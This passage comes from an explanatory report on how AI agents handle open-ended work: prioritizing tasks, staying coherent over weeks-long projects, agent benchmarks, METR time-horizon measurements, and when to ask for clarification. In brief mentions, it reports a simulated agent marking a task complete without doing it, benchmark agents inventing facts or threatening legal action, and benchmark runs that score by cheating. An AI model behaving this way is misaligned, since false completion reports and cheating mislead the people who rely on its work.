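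Some of OpenAI's examples require the agent to find work that nobody has requested. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This goes beyond reading a request in an inbox, but the search is still narrow because the purchase is known and the price is published. Finding the fryers would require an agent to decide which of many patterns in the company's data matter.

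Keverenge reports that Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. In Horvitz's terms, OpenAI has set the threshold for such actions so high that the agent always asks, however confident it is. This prevents the most serious mistakes but gives the user more to approve.

Dots compete with Muse, an agent from Meta. Both Keverenge and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presented the launch of Dots as OpenAI's response to Muse.

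Evidence on how users have received Dots is mostly anecdotal. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes the launch as generally well received. OpenAI first limited Dots to its more expensive plans, partly because they need so much computing power, chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz. The company also wanted to learn how people use them. On 2 December it extended them to its cheaper Plus plan.

In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) describes trying a Dot in his business. He already had an AI system with access to his documents, calendar and email, and at first he struggled to see what was new, though his business partner was enthusiastic immediately. After a few days, he began to see a difference. He could hand over a responsibility and didn't have to start each exchange himself. One user's first week can't show whether the agent's initiative saves more time than it takes to supervise. It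 would be more useful to measure the share of unrequested suggestions that real users accept over several months, and the number of real tasks the agent misses.

Users can reduce false alarms by narrowing what the agent watches. Caddy recommends starting with a specific person, deadline or project, and telling the assistant when a message wasn't useful. The analyst could set an agent to watch for emails from the hotel chain. But she would have to know in advance where problems are likely to arise, and she had no reason to suspect the fryers.

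## Setting priorities under an open-ended mandate

An agent that finds its own work will soon find more than it can do in a day. When a manager assigns a task, such as the report on late deliveries, the agent knows what to produce and when it has finished. An instruction to keep deliveries running smoothly doesn't specify either.

To act on such an aim, the agent has to break it into subgoals, such as moving the northern depots to the new carrier or finding out why the fryers keep coming back. It then has to estimate what each is worth and how long it will take, divide its time among them, and drop whatever doesn't fit. It also has to notice when the plan is wrong. If the deliveries are late because of problems in the company's own warehouse, changing the carrier won't help.

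### One day with too much work

Suppose an agent has taken over the operations analyst's job. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday it has five tasks, listed here in order of arrival, and it has to stop at 5 p.m. Each task is worth an invented number of points, which represent its value to the company. A task with a deadline earns its points only if the agent finishes it on time.

| Work | Hours | Due | Points |
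|---|---|---|---|
| Cost breakdown for finance | 3 | 17:00 | 3 |
| Sales forecast | 2 | 15:00 | 4 |
| Month-end figures | 2 | 13:00 | 10 |
| Removing duplicate delivery records | 1 | No deadline | 0 |
| Investigating the fryers | 3 | No deadline | 6 |

The agent has to remove the duplicates before it can produce correct month-end figures. If it takes the requests in order of arrival, it earns 7 points. It finishes the cost breakdown at noon and the forecast at two, then starts the month-end figures, discovers the duplicates, and delivers the figures at five, four hours late.

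A better method is to estimate what the company would lose if each piece of work waited until tomorrow, then divide that loss by the hours the work takes. The duplicates and the month-end figures belong together, so they are worth 10 points for three hours, or 3.3 an hour. The forecast is worth 2 an hour and the cost breakdown 1. The company would lose almost nothing if the fryers waited a day. Everything except the fryers fits into eight hours, and the agent earns 17 points if it does that work in order of deadline.

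At noon a restaurant that opens tomorrow reports that its ovens are missing. Finding them will take three hours, must be done by five, and is worth 8 points, or 2.7 an hour. The agent should drop the cost breakdown, which is worth the least per hour. It should still finish the forecast first, because the forecast is due at three and the search can start as late as two. This plan raises the total to 22 points.

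With this method, an agent that plans one day at a time may never get to the fryers, because work with a deadline comes first each day. Meanwhile, the company pays for more returns every week. Someone has to set aside time for this kind of work.

A simple program can rank tasks once it has each one's value, dependencies and expected hours. In *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), which examined the scheduling of computing tasks for simulated self-driving vehicles, a method that put time-critical tasks first beat 15 standard methods. Adding a small language model improved on it only when a surge of safety-critical tasks arrived partway through. In a job, the hard part is getting the information needed for the ranking, because nobody tells the agent what each task is worth or which tasks depend on others. Even the hours each task will take are uncertain. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether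 agents can predict and control how long they work, notes that agents keep making mistakes about time even when they can see timestamps.

When an agent sets priorities, its working time may also matter less than its colleagues' attention. In a study of 30 people for *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, participants accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with their current work. They accepted help prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even when they had to correct it the next morning.

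### Choosing between two tasks

The same paper's simulation, Proactivity-Gym, tests a small version of the Wednesday problem. In each scenario, two tasks at some point compete for the same limited time or resource. In one, a user has 20 minutes on the phone, enough for a 10-minute review of a computer monitor he wants to buy or a 20-minute discussion of its warranty, but not both. Orders close at noon, but he can add the warranty within 30 days. The agent has to discover the conflict itself, and it should then deal with the purchase and explicitly put off the warranty.

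Across 23 combinations of model and harness, agents attended to the urgent task immediately in 44% of runs and explicitly postponed the other task in 11%. Claude Opus 5 did both in 62% of runs in one harness and 41% in another. No other combination did both in more than 26% of runs.

These figures probably make agents look worse at choosing between tasks than they are. An agent that did the urgent task and said nothing about the other got no credit. The main runs also had the models' reasoning turned off, although turning it up to the highest setting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 10% to 17%. Two language models did the scoring, and one judged that agents had chosen the urgent task 57% of the time, the other 31%. The finding that agents rarely said they were postponing a task is firmer, and it matters in a job because a colleague who hears nothing about a request can't tell whether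 the agent has postponed it or forgotten it.

Agents can also fail to give up on a task. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives an agent several problems and one shared budget of actions. In one case, an agent with ten actions for six problems used all ten repairing its solution to the same problem, never got it right and left the other five untouched. Eight actions would have been enough to solve four of the others. The agent had acknowledged its budget at the start, but it responded to each error without considering whether its remaining actions would be better used on another problem.

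### Dozens of tasks in one session

Jaye and colleagues tested heavier loads with CORPGEN, a system of simulated office employees that they built at Microsoft. They gave an agent up to 46 short office tasks from OSWorld in one session of at most six hours. The tasks used Excel, Word, PowerPoint or several programs at once.

| Agent | 12 tasks | 46 tasks | 46 tasks with CORPGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
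| Microsoft's UFO2 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 16.7% | 8.7% | 16.3% |
| The same OpenAI agent with a hierarchical structure | 25.0% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

Each agent's completion rate fell by almost half as the load rose, but the number of finished tasks went up, from two of 12 to four of 46 for the basic OpenAI agent. Jaye and colleagues attribute the lower rates to four things: the context window fills up, details of tasks get mixed together, tasks depend on one another, and the agent has to reconsider its priorities at every step.

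CORPGEN addresses the last problem by planning at three levels. It breaks monthly goals into a ranked daily list of 6 to 12 tasks, and the agent picks its next action from that list instead of comparing all its tasks again. It gives up on a task after three failed attempts. Separate agents do research and operate the screen and return only their results, so the details of one task stay out of the others. CORPGEN also summarizes routine material and saves successful work as short demonstrations for similar tasks later.

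To find out which parts helped, Jaye and colleagues added them to UFO2 in stages, this time with a separate session for each type of program. UFO2 alone completed two of the 46 tasks, and adding planning and context management raised the total to four. Extra tools for planning, tracking and reflection did not increase the total, but the saved demonstrations raised it to seven. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* presents this gain of five tasks as a 3.5-fold improvement, from 4.3% to 15.2%. When all 46 tasks were in one session, the full system completed only four.

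More than half of the improvement therefore came from knowing how to do the tasks. This is weak evidence about prioritizing, because every task counted equally and an agent gained nothing by picking the more valuable ones. The evidence is also limited to models from 2025.

### Five hundred days as chief executive

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives agents an aim without a task list. The agent runs a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and is scored only on the cash it has after 500 simulated days. If the cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

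The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can search the company's records, but it can't see what the 26 groups of customers are willing to pay or how satisfied they are. Research takes days or weeks to produce results, and poor quality leads to cancellations later. Competitors improve and customers' expectations change over the same period. Each model had three runs.

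| Model | Cash after its best run | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 | 414 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $64,459 | 1 | 471 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $59,625 | 2 | 286 |
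| GLM 5.2 | $54,327 | 2 | 377 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | 0 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,166 | 1 | 419 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 | 401 |
| GLM 5.1 | Bankrupt | 3 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Bankrupt | 3 | 136 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Bankrupt | 3 | 137 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt | 3 | 36 |

Only three of the 16 models finished any run with more money than they started with, and none did so reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol made over $10 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The three models that never went bankrupt lost more than 60% of their money even in their best runs. The models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

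A simple program without a language model made $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. The comparison favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it and reported the best. Still, the result shows that a steady focus on a few customer groups could have been very profitable.

The more successful agents were better at working out where money would do the most. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put more of their advertising budget into the best channel for each customer group, which they could identify only from sales records. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put less there than the 20% that random choices would have. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately in the early weeks. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements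 for particular customer groups, which competitors are slower to copy, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20.

The models also planned differently. The notes of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 contained more contingency plans, though Chen and colleagues measured this crudely, by counting the word "if". Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in the run. Opus 4.7 decided early to spend less and wait, and finished its best run with 7% of its original money.

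With so few models, these comparisons can't show which habits caused the profits. But changing the harness had a clear effect. Fable 5 took fewer steps per simulated day and made less money in Claude Code than in the simple harness used for the main test, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Chen and colleagues suspect that the two products' instructions focus too much on programming.

CEO-Bench has no human comparison, but a similar test does. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents managed a simulated company's finances, and only 16% of their runs lasted to the end. Human experts with the same tools did far better. The agents were worse at deciding where to put resources than at analyzing individual situations.

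### Choosing the work and doing it

A poor result in CEO-Bench could come from choosing the wrong work or from doing the right work badly. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to tell which happened. GPT-5.6 Sol fills every role in a simulated online shop, and an agent acting as chief executive approves the others' proposals. Zeng and colleagues created ten business situations, ran each twice for eight weeks, and checked whether the company proposed and approved the right action. The company did both in 11 of 20 runs.

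In one situation, the company had four urgent problems and the capacity to deal with one. One problem was that its fastest-selling product came from its worst supplier, so the damage would keep growing. The other three looked more alarming but would have stayed limited. In both runs, the agents worked on the most alarming problem and spread the wrong priority in their messages to one another.

Another situation required almost no skill. Six products were off sale because the system listed them as out of stock, although the warehouse had them. The agent responsible for demand had the data and permission to put them back on sale, but its plan for the week covered other things. In both runs, the products went back on sale in the first week, after the agent responsible for supply wrote to the demand agent.

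The clearest comparison involves advertising. New products rank low in the shop's search results because they have no sales history, and early advertising loses money but helps build one. In one run, Zeng and colleagues told the agents to accept short-term losses to gain later sales. Over 26 weeks, the company spent about $1,700 on advertising and made a gross profit of $1,913 after that expense. An identical company whose agents didn't get this guidance spent about $50 and lost $7. The agents could run a profitable campaign but didn't keep one going without the guidance. This is a single pair of runs, and the profits leave out refunds and overheads.

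The agents planned only 11% of their work themselves. Another 58% was left over from the week before, and 31% came from colleagues' messages. Zeng and colleagues consider this realistic, since employees also inherit most of their work. But an agent that mostly works through tasks it has been given will seldom check whether they are the right ones.

### Errors that the tests show and errors that people suspect

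The finding that agents neglect slow payoffs has the best support because it appears in several quite different simulations. In *SidConArena* (2026), a trading game, agents made sensible decisions turn by turn but failed to invest early, so they had little to build on at the end. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that agents managing a supply chain gave too little weight to stock they had ordered but not yet received, a mistake people also make.

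*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a startup and choose its contracts. Repeated work for the same client builds trust, which can halve the effort later contracts need. The most successful models concentrated on one or two clients early, while most of the others spread their work among many and benefited little from trust.

Better budgeting skills might not be enough to fix this. *AllocBench* (2026) tests whether agents write a reusable script when it will save more effort on later tasks than it takes to write. Training a model on abstract budgeting problems sometimes failed to improve its decisions about scripts.

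Agents also take on too much, though the evidence is less clear-cut. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one contract at a time, but accepted four on the next turn and averaged seven at once over the run. Employees who work on several contracts slow down on each, so many contracts ran late. The instructions were partly responsible, because they encouraged agents to run contracts at the same time. Grok 4.20 kept one contract for 81 days without completing or canceling it.

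Working on the most alarming problem is an error that MiniCorp showed directly, but only in one situation and with one model.

The idea that agents do easy or measurable work first is plausible, because training tends to reward work that a program can check, but it is still conjecture. Testing it would require giving an agent an easy task and a harder, more valuable one with the same deadline, and none of these tests does that. In the R³-Bench case, the agent got stuck on a problem that the benchmark classes as easy, but at least two of the problems it ignored were also easy, so the case doesn't clearly support the idea.

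One case suggests that an agent was pursuing a proxy, a stand-in for the real aim. The supply agent in MiniCorp asked the demand agent to pause 19 listings for products that had sold out. The demand agent sent detailed replies and marked the task complete without pausing any of the listings. It may have treated closing the task as the goal, or it may simply have made a mistake. CEO-Bench could hardly reveal an agent mistaking its main measure, cash, for the real aim, because cash is the real aim there.

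### One score and several aims

A single score can count a strange outcome as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run in CEO-Bench, and Opus 4.8 lost all its customers about halfway through. Both still rank among the three best models because the benchmark scores only the cash on the last day. A real owner would also want a company that could keep earning money after the 500 days end.

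The agent also doesn't have to compare different kinds of benefit, because customer satisfaction, product quality and reputation affect the CEO-Bench score only through cash. The simulation leaves out compliance and security, where a company may have to spend money it will never earn back.

The operations analyst's mandate has no such common measure. Suppose express vans would raise on-time deliveries from 92% to 96% of the total, for $4,000 a month. She should book them if each percentage point is worth $1,500 to the company, which makes the gain worth $6,000, but not if a point is worth $500, which makes it worth $2,000. The sales director might give the first figure and the finance department the second. A better forecast of delivery times wouldn't settle the matter, since both sides already agree on what the vans would achieve.

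Results may not settle the question quickly either. Zeng and colleagues judged MiniCorp's decisions by whether they were correct instead of by profit, because eight weeks was too short for a correct repair to pay for itself. They could do this because they had designed each problem and knew the right response. With the vans, an agent could set out the cost and expected gain, but someone with authority over both budgets would have to decide how much a punctual delivery is worth.

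## Keeping a project coherent over several weeks

The price table the operations analyst built in the fourth week of the carrier project had to fit a decision from the first week. A project that long has hundreds of steps, and a mistake in an early one can spoil much of the later work.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a project takes 200 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance that all 200 steps succeed is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the chance rises to 0.999^200, or about 82%. In general:

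P = (1 − e × (1 − r))^n

Here e is the error rate per step, r is the share of errors the agent repairs in time, and n is the number of steps. Repairing 90% of errors helps exactly as much as making 90% fewer. Either change lets the agent take on a project about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every unrepaired error is fatal. Many real mistakes are harmless, which improves the odds of success. Mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands which depots should switch last will probably get the price table, the schedule and the letter to the drivers wrong. If errors cluster like this, more projects will have no errors than the formula predicts, and the rest will have several.

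### A constant risk of failure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, where the minutes are those a person would need. This chance of failing next, given success so far, is called the hazard. If it is constant, success halves with each further time horizon h, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

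P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would complete half of one-week projects, a quarter of two-week projects and 6% of four-week projects. In the model, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, so an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 12 weeks to complete 80% of four-week projects. For 99% reliability, tasks can be only about 1/70 as long as the 50% horizon, or about 35 minutes for the agent with the 40-hour horizon.

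Ord took the rough fit with the data as indirect evidence that long tasks are sequences of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Poor recovery corresponds to a low r in the formula for 200 steps.

The constant-hazard model never fit the data exactly. It predicts that 80% horizons are about a third as long as 50% horizons, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found them to be a quarter to a sixth as long. People also did better on long tasks than the model predicts. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would mean 6% succeeded at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

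In February 2026 he gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis based on the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

P(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

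| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

On these figures, an agent that matches a person's horizon would still finish fewer of the longest projects than the person would. Newer models had longer horizons but about the same k. The estimates are little guide to performance at very high reliability, because the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's.

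### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

A falling hazard would help an employer, because an agent that got through the first week would be less likely to fail in the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the curves cannot support this conclusion. A curve that compares many tasks of different lengths mixes changes in risk during a task with differences between tasks.

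Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and the hazard is constant within every task. It then succeeds at 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it to about 20%. The overall success rate falls more slowly because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, not because the agent becomes more reliable during a task.

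Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. If tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that succeeds at a task once will usually succeed at it again. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have passed all six runs on fewer than 2% of these tasks.

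Zhao used such repeated runs from METR's public data to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. The estimates show no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For five leading models in METR's original data, the results are evidence against both a constant and a falling average hazard. In a newer release of the data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method assumes that a long task behaves like an extended short one, which these data can't confirm because no task appears at two lengths. The hazard might also only appear to rise because human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

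Two good weeks therefore don't justify checking an agent less in the third. But the GPT-5 result suggests that a trial on closely similar projects would be informative, since an agent's success depends heavily on the task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR became interested in long tasks after observing that agents often had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many together (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). To measure this, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses experts' estimates.

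Agents then attempt the same tasks, and reviewers look for runs that gained their score by cheating. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The parts of a task also have to depend on each other, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

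During 2026, AI agents improved faster than the tests could measure. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contained few tasks hard enough to challenge it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

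METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with an updated suite that includes much longer tasks. According to The Information's account of the results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach four working weeks in about seven months.

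The pace of improvement is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person's speed and another's would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 40 hours into 92 or 17.

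A tenfold increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. Any forecast about month-long tasks depends on how difficulty grows at lengths where there is still little data.

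### From a week-long task to weeks of project work

An agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks may still be unable to do a week of the operations analyst's job. METR says its human times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. An employee who knows the company would do the same work faster, so 40 hours of that employee's work may count as a much longer task on METR's scale. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

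The November report included some less tidy work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from inside OpenAI suggest that human direction makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were completing only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. The kind of work evidently matters as well as its length, since the agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference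 (running trained models).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons in company data with those METR's trend implies for the same models. At 80% success, the implied horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of using METR's measurements. Some tasks that researchers give agents may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the internal horizons look too short. Even if these problems account for much of the gap, a horizon of days on METR's tasks could correspond to one of hours on everyday work.

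Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models that lead its capability index.

### How a project loses its thread

An agent can lose coherence in several ways, and each needs a different safeguard. The analyst's move to a new carrier can illustrate these failures.

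The simplest way for an agent to lose important information is to leave it out when summarizing old messages. By week three, a summary may omit the decision to switch the northern depots last, because nobody has mentioned it since week one. To prevent this, the agent can keep a plan file and update it as soon as anyone makes a decision, though it has to recognize that a decision has been made. For this project, the file would contain the aim, the conditions for calling the move finished, and each decision with its date, reason and author. A separate progress log would record what the agent did each day, what it checked and what is still open, so that nobody has to search through three weeks of daily entries to find a decision from week one.

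A model can also fail to use a fact that is still in its context window, because its attention is spread over weeks of emails and tool results. The agent avoids this by starting a new session with only the plan file, the latest log entries and the documents for the day's work.

Some evidence suggests that models can do better when they see less history. In the startup simulation YC-Bench, He and colleagues varied how many recent turns four models could see, from 20 to 50. Three earned the most with 30 turns and the fourth with 20. Too little history could also hurt, as GPT-5.4 Mini earned 123% more with 30 turns than with 20. With longer histories, the models generally took fewer actions per turn. In EdgeBench, however, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher with a larger context window, so the best length depends on the model and the work. A fresh session also helps only if the notes cover what the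 agent can no longer see.

Drift is harder to notice, because every step looks reasonable. Suppose the aim is fewer late deliveries, and the new carrier's emails are mostly about prices. The agent answers them, negotiates a discount, compares it with other carriers' offers, and by week three is running a cost-cutting project. To catch this, the harness can make the agent reread the aim at fixed intervals and state how its current work serves it. If the agent can't explain how the latest price comparison will reduce late deliveries, it should stop working on it.

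The most damaging failure may be an early mistake that the agent comes to treat as settled. Suppose that in week one it misreads a carrier's prices as including the fuel surcharge. It builds a price table on that reading, a budget on the table, and a recommendation to the finance department on the budget. If it later checks the surcharge in its own notes, it finds three documents that support the misreading because they were all based on it. Plan files and logs make this worse because they carry the mistake into every new session.

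Only something outside the agent's own record can expose such an error. The agent could run a test with a known answer, such as using its price table to recalculate an invoice the carrier has already issued. The missing surcharge would show up as a difference in the total. A second agent could also review the work. It should get the carrier's original documents and the finished table, but not the first agent's notes, so that it has to work out the prices itself.

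In the formula for 200 steps, tests and reviewers both raise r, the share of errors repaired. If a test catches 70% of errors, the chance of finishing without a lasting error rises from 13% to 55%. If a reviewer then catches 70% of what the test missed, 91% of errors get repaired and the chance rises to 84%. But if the reviewer misses the same errors as the test, the chance stays at 55%. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the first agent may well misread the surcharge the same way, so a different model or a human colleague could be a better choice.

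### From a vending machine to a startup

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's Vending-Bench (2025) was an early test of coherence over long periods. An agent ran a simulated vending machine business and had to deal with missed deliveries and unsatisfied customers. According to He and colleagues, every model sometimes got stuck in a loop of failure and rarely recovered. Some agents repeated the same actions, invented facts, or threatened legal action. The test now has a successor, Vending-Bench 2, and Anthropic has let an agent run a real shop.

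An agent running a vending machine gets quick feedback. If it sets a bad price, sales fall the next day. YC-Bench, from April 2026, is designed so that the consequences of a decision take longer to appear. The agent starts with $200,000 and runs a startup for a simulated year, which takes hundreds of turns. It sees only the last 20 turns, so it loses any older information unless it has saved that information on a scratchpad, which the harness includes in every prompt.

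The scratchpad matters because about a third of the clients are traps. They offer attractive rewards, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent then loses the reward and pays a penalty. Nothing identifies these clients in advance, so the agent has to recognize them from repeated failures and remember who they are. Failing to do this accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

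Each of 12 models had three runs, and only five made a profit on average. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Scratchpad entries per 100 turns | Contracts open at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Over $1 million | 0 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
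| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. This is only a correlation across 12 models, and Sonnet 4.6 wrote to it more often than GLM-5 but went bankrupt twice. What the notes contained and whether the agent followed them also mattered.

Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, covering topics in a consistent order. In roughly the first ten turns, it compared its estimates with finished contracts to learn how long work took. By about turn 20, it had written rules for how to work, such as working on one contract at a time. By turn 25, it had listed the clients to avoid. From then on, it tracked its success rate with each client and used this to choose contracts. The three leading models noticed that some clients' contracts required more work after the models accepted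 them, and wrote instructions never to deal with those clients again. They accepted such contracts about a quarter as often as the next-best model. Two-thirds of all the runs analyzed had no list of clients to avoid.

Useful notes therefore contained rules that applied to the next decision. Grok 4.20's notes were accurate but had little effect on what it did. It recorded that the company had one month of money left, and when only six days of money remained, it took a contract from a client for whom it had never completed one. Sonnet 4.6 wrote down the one-contract rule, which it broke on the next turn, and a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, but it inspected none of the four contracts it then accepted. It also stopped updating its notes, which still showed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

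He et al. describe coherence as a sequence in which an agent has to notice something, record it, retrieve it and act on it. In YC-Bench, the harness includes the agent's notes in every prompt, so the agent doesn't have to retrieve them. Sonnet 4.6's formula was in its prompt when it accepted the four contracts, so a better memory system would not have prevented that mistake. A harness that rejected contracts failing the formula might have prevented it. Even Opus 4.6 broke its own rules once, when it accepted a contract in August from a client on its list.

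These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may follow their notes more reliably. The simulated year also took Opus 4.6 only about 70 minutes on average. The simulation's rules never changed, so a correct note from January was still correct in December. Over four weeks on the carrier project, by contrast, the carrier could change its prices or the depot manager could leave, and the agent would have to find out that its plan file was out of date.

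## Judging when to ask and when to proceed

An agent that suspects its plan file is out of date can email someone to check. It can't do this for every doubt, because colleagues have their own work and part of the project may have to wait for the reply.

### What a question is worth

When an agent lacks a detail, it can guess or ask. Let p be the chance that its guess is wrong, L the cost of the error, and c the cost of asking, including both the interruption and the delay. The agent should ask if:

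p × L > c

On the new carrier's form, the agent doesn't know whether to put the day or the month first, so a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. Suppose the carrier sends back a form with the wrong format and the correction costs $4, while interrupting a colleague to ask costs the company $10 in working time. Guessing then has an expected cost of 0.5 × $4, or $2, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should pick a format and move on.

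The form also requires a minimum yearly volume. The agent can estimate it from last year's shipments and is 90% sure of the result, but a wrong figure would lock the company into a contract that costs it $20,000. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.1 × $20,000, or $2,000. Asking costs $10 plus perhaps $200 for a day's delay, so the agent should ask. The agent would need to be about 99% sure for guessing to make sense.

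Getting the contract wrong is expensive because the company can't undo it. If the company had two weeks to cancel and the finance department routinely checked contracts, the same mistake might waste only an hour of work. A question is also worth less if the other person may not know the answer. If the chance of a useful reply is only 50%, asking about the volume saves $1,000 on average, still well above the cost of asking.

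The hardest number to estimate is p, the probability that the agent will make a mistake if it proceeds without asking. An agent that hasn't noticed a gap in its instructions acts as if p were zero, so it won't ask, however serious the mistake would be.

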